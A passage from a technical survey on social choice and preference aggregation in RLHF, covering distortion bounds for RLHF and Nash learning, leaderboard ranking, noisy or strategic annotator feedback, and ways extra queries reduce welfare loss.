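| 3 | 0.214 | 0 | 0.702 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| 4 | 0.505 | 0.291 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |
| … | | | | | |
| 10 | 0.343 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.170 | 51.2% |

If annotators compare almost only neighbours in the chain, the Bradley–Terry fit can match all these win rates. The reward then rises at each step, so the last alternative gets the highest reward. With ten alternatives, RLHF chooses alternative 10, which has about half the welfare of alternative 1. Comparing the two directly would reveal the mistake, because alternative 1 beats alternative 10 by 67.5% to 32.5%.

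Average utility approaches zero as the chain gets longer, so the ratio grows without bound, but slowly. At β = 5, a tenfold loss requires a chain of more than 200 alternatives. As with the exponential example, the theorem shows that no general guarantee exists, but not that losses this large are common.

### Why Nash learning keeps its guarantee

Under a KL limit, both players in the Nash learning game must choose an allowed policy. Let π_N be the equilibrium policy and π* the allowed policy with the highest welfare. The game is symmetric, so π_N wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any allowed policy, including π*.

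The linearization lemma limits the win rate of any response x against any response y:

win rate of x against y − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) W(x) − c W(y)

where c is now the slope σ(β) − 1/2. Averaging this over responses x from π_N and y from π* gives

0 ≤ (β/4) W(π_N) − c W(π*)

The left side is 0 because π_N wins at least half the time. Rearranging gives

W(π*) ≤ (β/(4c)) × W(π_N) = D(β) × W(π_N)

This completes the proof, which holds for every population, reference policy and KL limit. The lower bound of D(β) from the earlier section on noise also applies here, because a KL limit may be too loose to matter. So no method can guarantee more average welfare from one comparison per person.

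The proof works because Nash learning has to do well against every policy the developer could have chosen, including the best one. RLHF's reward instead reflects how responses do against whichever other responses happened to be in the comparison data. In the example with a, b and c, a policy that produces b would lose 73% of its comparisons to one that produces a, so Nash learning chooses a.

The form of the limit hardly matters either. The proof requires an equilibrium, which exists if any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed and the set of allowed policies includes its boundary. Gölz and colleagues note that the limit can therefore use other measures of distance from the reference policy, such as the χ² divergence. The same argument covers a single KL limit shared among many prompts, if the players compete on their average win rate over those prompts.

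The proof does need the true win rate for every pair of responses. The sampling scheme doesn't change these win rates, but it affects how much data is needed to learn them. If c is 21,000 times as common as either a or b in the comparison data, annotators compare a with b only about once in 220 million comparisons. Nash learning needs a fair number of these comparisons to establish that a beats b, unless its preference model can infer this from similar responses. A developer who uses Nash learning therefore still has good reason to collect comparisons between the responses that the language model is likely to produce.

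### From limits to penalties

Most training methods use a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that every policy that is optimal with a penalty is also optimal with some limit, and vice versa. The first direction is easy to see for RLHF. If a policy has the highest reward after subtracting the penalty, then no policy at the same distance or closer can have a higher reward, because its penalty would be no larger and its reward after the penalty would be higher.

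The argument for Nash learning is similar. Let K be the equilibrium policy's KL divergence from the reference policy when that divergence is penalized. Any other policy within distance K has a penalty that is no larger. If it also won more than half of its comparisons against the equilibrium policy, it would have the higher payoff, and the equilibrium policy wouldn't be an equilibrium. The equilibrium policy therefore wins at least half of its comparisons against every policy within distance K. By the proof above, its welfare is at least 1/D(β) of the highest welfare among those policies.

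This version of the guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the benchmark now depends on how far the trained policy moved. With a very large penalty, the policy barely moves, and the guarantee compares it only with other policies that barely move. A developer who uses a penalty should therefore also check whether the policy moved as far as intended.

### A better guarantee is not always a better result

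D(β) limits Nash learning's loss in the worst case, but RLHF can still do better on a particular population. Suppose that β = 10, there is no KL limit, and annotators compare every pair equally often:

| Share of people | Utility for a | Utility for b | Utility for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Response a beats b by 57% to 43% and c by 80% to 20%, so Nash learning always produces a, which has welfare 0.6. But b wins almost every comparison with c, so b's average win rate is 71%, compared with 69% for a. RLHF therefore produces b, which has welfare 0.82. Including the poor response c helps RLHF because b's large margin over c shows that nearly everyone finds b worth having. Nash learning doesn't use this information when a beats both other responses.

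Neither method does better on every population, and the theorems don't establish which does better on typical ones. They show that RLHF's performance depends heavily on which comparisons people make, while Nash learning's guarantee holds for any mix of comparisons with enough data on every pair. The choice between them also depends on the drawbacks of Nash learning described in the previous section.

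For either method, a good ratio doesn't imply a good model. In the example with a, b and c, the best allowed policy has welfare 0.1, although a response worth almost 1 exists. Only a better reference policy or a looser limit could close that gap.

### What the bounds mean for leaderboards

Leaderboards that rank language models often use the same statistical fit as RLHF. In Chatbot Arena, which Gölz and colleagues discuss, a user enters a prompt and picks the better of two responses from anonymous models. The site fits a single Bradley–Terry score to each model and ranks the models by score. There is no reference policy and no KL limit, so the bounds for voting rules apply, with models as the alternatives. The population consists of user–prompt pairs, and a model's welfare, which Gölz and colleagues call its usability, is the average utility of its responses.

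If the site draws the two models in each comparison independently from the same distribution, the top-ranked model is the Borda winner. In the known examples with β = 5, another model on the list is up to 3.48 times as usable as the Borda winner, and Alipour and Goyal's bound limits this ratio to 5.07.

The ratio is likely to be smaller among capable models. The earlier example of a tie at β = 5 can also describe two models. Model y solves a hard type of prompt that makes up 20% of the total and model x fails on it completely, while users slightly prefer x, by 0.1 in utility, on the other 80%. The size of the mistake in treating them as equals depends on how good they both are at the easier prompts:

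| Utility on the easier prompts | Usability of x | Usability of y | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| x 0.1, y 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| x 0.9, y 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 1.17 |

The difference in usability is 0.12 in both cases. A company deciding which model to buy may find that difference more useful than the ratio, but the leaderboard shows neither.

The way the site pairs models is a more serious concern. Gölz and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena as showing new and highly ranked models more often than others, and the choice of pairs adapts to earlier results. This violates the assumption of independent draws, so the upper bound no longer applies. In the extreme case, each new model would compete almost exclusively with the current leader. As in the chain of alternatives described above, every new leader could then narrowly beat the last one and get a higher score, while average usability fell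 by half over nine changes of leader. A real leaderboard compares each model with many others, which makes such a chain much less likely. Gölz and colleagues ask whether adaptive sampling introduces a systematic bias, but they don't claim that Chatbot Arena's ranking has this fault.

Copeland and maximal lotteries both use the win rate of each pair separately, so once a site has enough comparisons of every pair, it doesn't matter that some pairs met more often. Alipour and Goyal's later upper bound for Copeland, 2D(β), therefore holds even with adaptive sampling, as long as the sampling doesn't change which users and prompts each pair gets. A maximal lottery has the better bound, D(β), but it returns probabilities, so a site that wants to publish a ranking would still have to decide how to order the models. A site that prefers to keep the Bradley–Terry fit can give every pair equal weight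 in the loss, however often the two models met. The fit then ranks models by Borda score again, which restores the 2D(β) bound.

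## What if some of the feedback is mistaken or dishonest?

When two people choose different responses, they may want different things, or one of them may be wrong. If the question is which of two answers gives the correct boiling point of water, votes are evidence about which one is right. Conitzer and colleagues point out that RLHF methods treat every comparison this way, assuming that people's choices reflect a true reward function, apart from noise.

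### One true ranking, reported with errors

The Marquis de Condorcet analysed voting in this way in the 18th century. Suppose that one of two alternatives is really better, and each voter independently identifies it with probability 0.6. The majority is then right 65% of the time with three voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

For more alternatives, Condorcet imagined that each voter compares every pair and gets each one right with the same probability p, which is above 1/2. A voter whose answers form a cycle starts again. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, write this as a probability for each ballot:

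P(ballot) proportional to φ^d, where φ = (1 − p)/p

Here d is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs that the ballot and the true ranking order differently. This is the Mallows model from the section on noise. With three alternatives and p = 2/3, a voter submits the true ranking 38% of the time and its exact reverse 5% of the time.

If voters are independent, the probability of a set of ballots is proportional to φ raised to the ballots' total distance from the true ranking. Since φ is below 1, the ballots are most probable under the ranking with the smallest total distance to them. Kemeny's rule chooses that ranking, so it gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true ranking under the Mallows model.

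*Voting rules as error-correcting codes* (Procaccia, Shah and Zick, 2016) gives an example with five ballots. Two rank the alternatives a, b, c, and the other three rank them a, c, b; b, a, c; and c, a, b. The table shows the total distance from these ballots to each of the six possible rankings. The last column gives each ranking's probability of being the true one if p = 2/3 and all six were equally likely beforehand.

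| Possible truth | Total distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 4 | 58.4% |
| a, c, b | 5 | 29.2% |
| b, a, c | 7 | 7.3% |
| c, a, b | 8 | 3.7% |
| b, c, a | 10 | 0.9% |
| c, b, a | 11 | 0.5% |

Kemeny's rule returns a, b, c. Each extra disagreement halves the probability, because φ = 1/2.

If there is one true ranking, at least one of the majorities in a cycle must be mistaken. In the first section's cycle, Kemeny's rule overrides the narrowest majority, c's 60 to 40 win over a, and returns the ranking a, b, c.

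Other rules can be maximum-likelihood estimates under other noise models, but *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer, 2012) shows that this is true of only some common rules when votes are independent. A rule that isn't a maximum-likelihood estimate under any noise model may still find the truth, given enough votes.

### How many votes reveal the truth?

A rule that follows majorities recovers the true ranking whenever the majority is right about every pair. Under the Mallows model, a voter orders any given pair correctly with probability at least p. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the majority of n voters gets a given pair wrong is at most e^(−2n(p − 1/2)²). There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that the majority gets any of them wrong is at most m(m − 1)/2 times that bound.

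With p = 0.6, 341 votes are therefore enough for a 95% chance of recovering a ranking of ten alternatives, and 576 are enough for a hundred. The number grows only with the logarithm of m. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no rule can do better than logarithmic growth, and that Kemeny's rule with random tie-breaking needs the fewest votes. Kemeny rankings are hard to compute when there are many alternatives, but Copeland is easy and also achieves logarithmic growth.

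| Rule | Votes needed to recover the whole ranking |
|---|---|
| Kemeny, Copeland | order log m |
| Borda | at most order m² log m |
| Plurality | at least exponential in m |

Plurality does badly because it ranks alternatives by their first-place votes, and the worst alternatives get so few that they are hard to tell apart. With a hundred alternatives and p = 0.6, plurality needs more than 20 quadrillion votes for a 75% chance of getting the whole ranking right.

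That comparison is unfair to plurality if the aim is only to find the best alternative. The best alternative gets a third of the first-place votes and the next best gets two ninths, so about 120 votes are enough for a 95% chance of electing the best one.

The number of voters needed to recover a true ranking also depends on the form of the ballot. Caragiannis and Micha (2017), in *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes*, study voters who each approve a set of alternatives. Recovering the ranking takes exponentially many voters if everyone approves the same number of alternatives, but only polynomially many if each voter approves a random number. Annotators of model responses usually see only a few of them. Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos (2020), in *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings*, cover this case by extending the Mallows model to partial ballots, and find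 nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the number of votes needed if every pair appears often enough.

### When the noise model is wrong

Real mistakes needn't follow the Mallows model, and Caragiannis and colleagues cite experiments in which they clearly didn't. They therefore ask which rules recover the true ranking under any noise that makes a ballot less likely the farther it is from that ranking. When distance is measured by Kendall tau, two large families of rules do this given unlimited votes. One includes Kemeny, Copeland and other rules that return the majority order whenever the majorities form a complete ranking. The other includes plurality, Borda and other rules that reward high positions on the ballot. Both families also succeed when distance is measured by how many places the alternatives have moved, either in total or for the one that moved most.

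The two families can still disagree when votes are limited. Suppose four people rank a, b, c, two rank b, a, c, three rank b, c, a, and two rank c, a, b. Majority voting puts a first because a beats each rival 6 to 5. But b has more first places and more top-two places than a, so every rule in the second family puts b first.

Modal ranking, which returns the ranking that the most voters submitted, is still more robust. *Secure Order Based Voting Using Distributed Tallying* (2022) credits the rule to a 2014 paper by Caragiannis and co-authors. The rule returns the true ranking whenever that is the most common ballot, whatever the other ballots look like. *Evaluating approval-based multiwinner voting in terms of robustness to noise* reports a similar advantage for the corresponding rule in committee elections.

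This robustness requires far more votes. With ten alternatives and p = 0.6, only about one ballot in 4,200 matches the true ranking exactly, and each of the nine rankings that swap one adjacent pair is two thirds as common. Modal ranking would need hundreds of thousands of votes to distinguish the true ranking from these, while Copeland would need at most 341.

All of these results assume that voters are independent. In *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka call this assumption unrealistic when voters influence one another. Annotators who follow the same mistaken instruction aren't independent either, so adding more of them makes the wrong answer look more certain.

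### Errors without probability

To cover shared mistakes, Procaccia and colleagues drop the assumption that errors are random. They assume only that the ballots' average distance from the truth is at most t. An adversary can distribute the errors in any way within that limit.

Kemeny's rule still gives a guarantee, and its proof takes two steps. Let K be the Kemeny ranking and T the truth. The Kemeny ranking is at least as close to the ballots as T is, so its average distance from them is also at most t. For each ballot, the distance from K to T is at most the distance from K to the ballot plus the distance from the ballot to T. Averaging over the ballots gives

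distance from K to T ≤ t + t = 2t

One can avoid computing a Kemeny ranking by choosing the submitted ballot that is closest on average to all the others. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this ballot is within 3t of the true ranking.

In general, no rule can guarantee an error below about 2t, where t is the voters' average error. If half the voters swap the top two alternatives and the rest report the truth, then t = 1/2. The ballots look the same whichever half is right, so any rule may end up one full swap, or 2t, from the truth, however many people vote.

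A rule that knows t may do better on particular ballots. In the five-ballot example with t = 1.5, only the first three rankings in the table are close enough to the ballots to be the true ranking. The ranking a, b, c is within one swap of each of these three, while the general guarantee allows three swaps.

When errors are independent, the worst-case guarantee is much weaker than what voting can achieve. Under the Mallows model with ten alternatives and p = 0.6, the average ballot disagrees with the true ranking on 11.6 of the 45 pairs. The 2t guarantee allows 23 wrong pairs, about as many as a random ranking would have, even though 341 independent votes would probably recover the true ranking exactly. In tests on two real datasets, Procaccia and colleagues found that their worst-case rules did better than many well-known rules, as long as the supplied value of t was a reasonable overestimate.

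### Wrong labels in reward learning

Suppose that each label in a preference dataset has a probability ε of being recorded the wrong way round. A true win rate P then becomes

(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(P − 1/2)

If each comparison is flipped at random with probability ε < 1/2, every win rate moves towards 1/2 by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. Borda scores move in the same way, so the fitted rewards keep their order if annotators compare all pairs equally often and each response has its own score. Maximal lotteries don't change either. But telling apart responses of similar quality takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is 1.6 times as many for ε = 10% and 25 times as many for ε = 40%.

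Flips do more damage when annotators don't compare every pair, because they shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. Suppose that everyone has the same utilities (1 for a, 0.8 for b, 0.6 for d and 0 for c) and that β = 5. Annotators compare only a with c, d with c, and b with d. The table shows the reward gaps that a Bradley–Terry fit finds:

| Gap | Without flips | With 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
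| a over c | 5.00 | 2.14 |
| d over c | 3.00 | 1.83 |
| b over d | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| b over c (the sum of the last two) | 4.00 | 2.61 |

With the flips, b gets a higher reward than a, although nobody has that preference.

If the developer knows ε, a corrected loss removes this bias. Let ℓ₊ be the usual loss for the recorded label and ℓ₋ the loss for the opposite label. The corrected loss is

((1 − ε)ℓ₊ − εℓ₋) / (1 − 2ε)

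Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the original labels, so with unlimited data the fit is the same as if there had been no flips. The correction also works for DPO, which uses the same loss.

With limited data, the correction can make matters worse. If a pair has only one label, the ordinary loss already pushes the two rewards apart without limit, and subtracting εℓ₋ does so harder. A more cautious variant, label smoothing, adds the opposite label's loss instead, minimizing (1 − ε)ℓ₊ + εℓ₋. For a pair with one label, this limits the reward gap to ln((1 − ε)/ε), or about 2.2 for ε = 10%. But label smoothing shrinks the gaps further instead of restoring them.

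Errors may also be deliberate. Suppose that an adversary controls up to a share ε of the answers for every pair. Each win rate can then be wrong by at most ε. A maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons according to the corrupted data, so its true win rate against the best response is at least 1/2 − ε. Putting this into the linearization lemma gives

W(best) ≤ D(β) × W(lottery) + ε/c

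where c is again σ(β) − 1/2. At β = 5, an adversary with 5% of the answers adds about 0.10 to the possible loss, on a utility scale from 0 to 1. The same steps for RLHF without a KL limit give 2D(β) and 3ε/c, so the addition is about 0.30. These are useful limits only if the best response has a much higher average utility than the added loss.

The limits also depend on the adversary controlling the same share of each pair's comparisons. With 20 responses and comparisons spread evenly across pairs, each response appears in 10% of the data. An adversary who controls 5% of the dataset can therefore control half of the comparisons involving one chosen response and change its average win rate by up to 50 percentage points.

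*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites several methods for resisting such attacks. One, by Debmalya Mandal and co-authors, handles an adversary who can alter both the responses and the labels in a fraction ε of the samples. Others, by Alexander Bukharin, Jie Cheng and their respective co-authors, handle only flipped labels.

A simple defence is to limit how much any one label can influence the fit. In the usual loss, a label pulls on the reward gap with a force equal to the probability the model gives to the opposite answer, so labels that strongly contradict the model pull hardest. Suppose the developer limits this force to 1/2. If the true win rate is 99.3% and 5% of labels are flipped, the usual fit predicts 94.4% and the limited fit predicts 97.0%. But if annotators really are split 60 to 40, the limited fit predicts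 66.7%, because it discounts the minority's labels just as it discounts mistakes.

### When lying pays

Unlike an adversary, who may want to spoil the result, a strategic annotator only wants a result they like better, and reward learning can give them a reason to lie. In an earlier example, 51 people rank a, b, c and 49 rank b, c, a, so the Borda rule and the fitted reward put b first. If the 51 claim to prefer c to b, the Borda points become 102 for a, 100 for c and 98 for b, so their favourite, a, wins. If the 51 value b at 0.9 and the 49 value only b, this lowers average utility from 0.95 to 0.51.

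Some methods fit a separate reward for each annotator and then maximize the average. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that lying can pay here too. In their example, one annotator values response a at 0.5 and b at 0.75, and the other values a at 0.5 and b at 0. Honest answers lead to a, which has the higher average. But each response has two features, and the first annotator, who doesn't care about the second feature, can pretend to dislike it:

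| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator's true utility | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| First annotator's claimed utility | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second annotator's utility | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average using the true utilities | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Average using the claimed utilities | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The lie leads to b, which raises the first annotator's utility by half and lowers average utility by a quarter.

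Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single liar can cause the loss of nearly all the available welfare. Their proof uses a population in which one annotator can claim preferences as strong as everyone else's combined. That can happen if the method fits separate rewards without a common scale, but not if it pools the data and everyone answers the same number of questions, because one person among a thousand can then change a win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

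How often annotators lie for this reason probably depends on their stake in how the model turns out. Annotators paid per comparison usually have little. Users who vote on a public leaderboard, or members of a group that the model often discusses, may have more.

### The welfare price of honesty

A strategyproof method removes the incentive to lie, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average utility, even with unlimited data.

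The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. It states that if a deterministic rule is strategyproof and at least three alternatives can win, the rule always picks the favorite of one fixed voter, the dictator. Suppose the dictator values a at 1 and b at slightly less, while everyone else values b at 1 and a at almost nothing. The rule picks a, which has an average utility of about 1/k, even though b's average utility is almost 1.

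Lotteries don't avoid the problem. Allan Gibbard showed that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed alternatives. Suppose, as in the earlier example where random dictatorship did badly, that each annotator has a different favourite but they all share a good second choice. Dictatorships never choose it. If there are enough alternatives, the two-alternative rules seldom do either, because their pairs are fixed in advance and the shared second choice could be any of many alternatives.

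Random dictatorship guarantees at least 1/k of the best average utility, because it picks each person's favourite with probability 1/k, and that favourite is worth at least as much to them as the response with the highest average utility. The loss can be smaller when there are few responses. With 1,000 annotators and ten responses, picking a response uniformly at random secures at least a tenth of the best average utility. It is also strategyproof, because it ignores the annotators' answers. The 1/k limit matters for language models because they can produce far more responses than there are annotators.

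Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by restricting preferences and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features. It has three steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that person's own comparisons.
2. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the median weights, allowing for the least favourable weights that are still plausible given the data.

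The median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose three annotators give brevity weights of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.27 and the median is 0.1, so both favour short answers. If the first annotator claims a weight of −5 instead, the average falls to −1.33, which favours long answers, while the median stays at 0.1.

This works only if the policy can set each feature independently of the others. The best policy then depends only on the sign of each median weight, and a false report can't change a sign in the liar's favour. Real features often conflict; for example, an answer can't be both as brief and as detailed as possible. An annotator may then gain by lying about one feature to influence another.

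Kleine Buening and colleagues show that an annotator can gain at most order √(d/n) by lying, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. The constant depends on how well each annotator's comparisons cover everything the policy might do. They bound the welfare loss by two terms, one of order √(d/k), where k is the number of annotators, and one of order k√(d/n), which also depends on how well the data cover the best policy. With 100 annotators and 10 features, each annotator would need to make ten million comparisons to bring the second term down to 0.1, ignoring constants and coverage.

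The first term is supposed to shrink to zero as the number of annotators grows, because the median approaches the average. This is true when weights are spread symmetrically, but the proof assumes it for any distribution without heavy tails. If 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.34, while the median of a large group is −0.1. The method then minimizes a feature it should maximize, and adding annotators doesn't fix this. Like majority rule, the median ignores how strongly people feel, which is also why annotators gain nothing by exaggerating.

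### Error or real disagreement?

The protections against bad labels all discount answers that don't fit the rest, which may include those of a real minority. Suppose 90% of people share the same utilities and 10% have exactly the opposite ones. With one comparison per person, the win rates are the same as if everyone shared the majority's utilities and 10% of answers were flipped at random. The corrected loss would then remove the minority's influence altogether.

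In that case, the best response stays the same because the majority is much larger and cares just as much, but it can change when the minority cares more. Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe, and the model can suggest a dish with wine or a similar one without it. Three quarters of people value the wine dish at 1 and the dish without wine at 0.9. The other quarter don't drink, so they value the wine dish at 0 and the dish without wine at 1. At β = 5, the dish without wine wins 53% of comparisons, and its average utility is 0.925, compared with 0.75 for the wine dish.

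Now suppose the developer screens annotators with a test question that treats the wine dish as the correct answer. This removes almost everyone who doesn't drink. The wine dish then wins 62% of the remaining comparisons, and the average utility of the result falls by 0.175.

The screening would be right if those annotators were instead paid to promote the dish without wine. In that case, the real users would all slightly prefer the wine dish, and keeping the false votes would lower their welfare by 0.1. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so the developer has to judge how likely each one is. Given the losses in the two cases, keeping the answers is better if they are more than 36% likely to be sincere.

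## What extra information lowers the loss?

People with very different utilities can cast the same votes, and no rule can distinguish them from the votes alone. Extra information narrows the possibilities. It can be a few numbers from each voter, a second answer from each annotator, the features of each response, or the groups that users belong to.

### A few questions about value

*Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies rules in which each person ranks the alternatives and is then asked to value a few of them. In the simplest rule, each person gives values for their top λ alternatives, their other alternatives count as zero, and the alternative with the highest total wins.

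The 90 ballots from the section on exact rankings illustrate this. Each of a, b and c is the favourite of 30 people, and everyone ranks d second. Suppose again that a's supporters value all four alternatives at 0.25, while everyone else values their favourite and d at 0.5 each and the other two at 0.

| Total value | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True total | 7.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| Counting first choices only | 7.5 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
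| Counting the top two choices | 7.5 | 15 | 15 | 37.5 |

A rule that uses only rankings might pick a, which has a fifth of d's welfare. Asking each person one question rules out a, and the rule then picks b or c. d has 1.67 times the welfare of either. Asking each person two questions reveals that d is best. If everyone had instead put their whole point on their favourite, the second question would have shown that d had no value to anyone.

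The distortion of this rule is at most 1 + (m − 1)/λ. To see why, let y be the winner and x the best alternative. The total value reported for x is at most the total reported for y. If the rule didn't ask someone about x, that person ranks at least λ alternatives above it, so x is worth no more to them than the average of the λ values they reported. Summed over these people, the value of x is at most 1/λ times the combined reported totals of the other m − 1 alternatives, and none of those totals exceeds y's.

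The proof doesn't need a common scale such as unit-sum, because people report actual values, but those values must still be comparable between people. If every answer is only within a factor of two of the truth, the same proof still works, but the bound is four times as large.

With many alternatives, searching the ranking works better than starting at the top. Under Amanatidis and colleagues' second rule, each person reports the value of their favourite, and binary search then finds how far down their ranking alternatives are still worth at least a given fraction of that value. With one cut-off, the fraction is 1/√m. The favourite keeps its own value, every other alternative at or above the cut-off gets the cut-off value, and the rest count as zero. Rounding down loses at most a factor of √m, and the ignored values add at most another √m, so distortion is at most 2√m. With k cut-offs evenly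 spaced on a logarithmic scale, the bound is 2m^(1/(k+1)).

| Rule | Alternatives | Questions per person | Distortion is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top values | 100 | 8 | 13.4 |
| One cut-off | 100 | 8 | 20 |
| Top values | 1,000,000 | 21 | 47,620 |
| One cut-off | 1,000,000 | 21 | 2,000 |
| Top values | 1,000,000 | 401 | 2,495 |
| Twenty cut-offs | 1,000,000 | 401 | 3.9 |

With one cut-off, searching has the better guarantee only when there are more than about 400 alternatives. Both rules assume that everyone has ranked all the alternatives, which few people could do with that many.

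In general, order log² m questions are enough to keep distortion below a constant. Under unit-sum, this is still true if people answer only the easier question of whether one alternative is at least, say, twice as good as another. *Beyond the worst case* proves that a deterministic rule with λ questions per person has distortion of at least m^(1/(3λ))/8, so keeping distortion below a constant takes at least order log m questions. Anshelevich and colleagues record a conjecture that order log m is also enough.

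### Threshold approvals and the number of bits

A single question can cover all the alternatives. In a threshold approval vote, which Gerdus Benadè and co-authors studied for public budgets in 2017, each voter marks every alternative worth at least t to them. With the utilities in the first table and t = 1/2, d gets 60 approvals, b and c get 30 each, and a gets none. If each voter's favourite were worth 1 to them and every other alternative 0, d would get no approvals.

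A random threshold gives a good guarantee under unit-sum utilities, though no fixed threshold suits every population. We draw t from 1/2, 1/4, …, 1/2^J with equal probability, ask everyone which alternatives they value at t or more, and elect the alternative with the most approvals.

- For each t, the winner's welfare is at least t times its share of approvals, which is at least t times x's share.
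- For someone who values x at u, the thresholds that x meets add up to at least u − 1/2^J. So t times x's share of approvals, added up over all J thresholds, is at least W(x) − 1/2^J.

The expected welfare of the winner is therefore at least (W(x) − 1/2^J)/J. Since W(x) is at least 1/m, the distortion is at most J/(1 − m/2^J). This bound is 11.1 for 100 alternatives and ten thresholds, and 25.5 for a million alternatives and 24 thresholds. With a million alternatives, no lottery based on rankings alone can guarantee a distortion below 500.

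Umang Bhaskar and co-authors showed in 2018 that distortion can approach 1 as the number of voters grows, if each person's threshold is drawn separately and uniformly between 0 and 1. Someone who values an alternative at 0.3 then approves it 30% of the time, so its expected share of approvals equals its welfare. The programs that voted with probability proportional to utility used the same idea. Random thresholds require many more voters than alternatives, because the best alternative may have welfare of only 1/m and would then get about one approval from every m people. People also have to judge whether something is worth, say, 0.37 of their total, which rankings were meant to avoid.

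These methods require answers of very different lengths. Debmalya Mandal and co-authors count the bits each voter must send, including those for the ranking. A full ranking of 1,000 alternatives takes about 8,500 bits, and the stable lottery rule then guarantees a distortion of 63. If each voter instead names their top 100 alternatives, at 10 bits each, and gives each one's value rounded down to a power of two, at 4 bits each, the answer takes 1,400 bits. Picking the alternative with the highest total then guarantees a distortion of about 23, without a lottery. Amanatidis and colleagues note that their own rule for top values is very similar to one that Mandal and co-authors proposed independently. In 2020, Mandal, Nisarg Shah and David Woodruff showed that, up to logarithmic factors, achieving a distortion of D with m alternatives takes order m/D bits per voter if the questions are fixed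 in advance, and order m/D³ if they may be random.

### A second answer from each annotator

Annotators of model responses usually give one bit each. Halpern and colleagues describe two populations that such data can't distinguish, because one is indifferent and the other evenly split between strong opposing preferences. At β = 5, for example:

| Population | Utility for x | Utility for y | Win rate of x | Same answer if asked twice |
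|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.5 for everyone | 0.5 for everyone | 50% | 50% |
| Split | 1 for half, 0 for the others | 0 for half, 1 for the others | 50% | 98.7% |

Average utility is 0.5 in every case, so the difference matters only to someone who also cares about inequality. But when the split is uneven, the same missing information hides differences in average utility. This happens, for example, when a fifth of people strongly prefer y and the rest barely prefer x.

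Asking the same question twice distinguishes the two populations in the table. But in general, no fixed number of repetitions is enough to determine average utility, as the section on noise explained. If people always choose the response they prefer, repeating a question adds no information. Asking the same person two different questions can provide more information, if the researcher knows how the questions are related.

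*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) gets this relation from known features. Utility is again a weighted sum of a response's features, and each person's weight vector has length 1, which provides the common scale. The researcher can also choose which responses to compare and find a pair that differs in any desired combination of features.

Under these assumptions, even one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Suppose that 60% of people give detail a weight of 0.1 and humour a weight of 0.995, while 40% give detail a weight of −1 and humour a weight of 0. If x is one unit more detailed than y and otherwise the same, 60% pick x, although its average utility is 0.34 lower. If x is also 0.11 units less humorous than y, the 60% switch to y and nobody picks x. The size of the change needed to reverse a choice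 shows how weak the preference was.

A different person can answer each question. If each comparison points in a random direction in the space of features, the average direction people choose is proportional to their average weights. The number of people needed grows only polynomially with the number of features and the accuracy required.

One comparison per person still doesn't reveal how much people differ. Suppose half of one population has weights (1, 0) and the other half has (−1, 0), while the weights in a second population point evenly in all directions. Every question splits both populations 50 to 50. But if we ask each person about the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), people in the first population always give the same answer to both questions, and people in the second do so half the time. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person determine the entire distribution of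 weights, so a developer can maximize any measure of welfare that depends on it. They extend the results to noisy choices. Halpern and colleagues report a similar result by Keertana Chidambaram and co-authors for Bradley–Terry choices.

A single answer can also be enough if it records how strong the preference is. In one version, people answer only when they strongly prefer one of the two responses, so an intensely split population answers and an indifferent one never does. One such comparison per person also determines the whole distribution.

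### Best-of-three choices

Picking the best of three responses links several comparisons in one answer, so the dataset doesn't have to record who gave which answers. Consider two populations whose members always choose what they prefer:

| Population | Rankings | Wins in each pair | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | half a, b, c; half c, b, a | 50% | a 50%, c 50% |
| Second | half b, a, c; half c, a, b | 50% | b 50%, c 50% |

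Both populations have the same pairwise win rates, but choices among three options show that b is nobody's favourite in the first and a is nobody's favourite in the second. Halpern and colleagues report that, in a model by Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and co-authors, best-of-three choices identify the distribution of utilities almost completely if its structure meets suitable conditions. This fits the earlier finding that identifying hidden types of annotators requires rankings of at least three responses.

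### How long people take

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to recover average utility from one choice per anonymous person.

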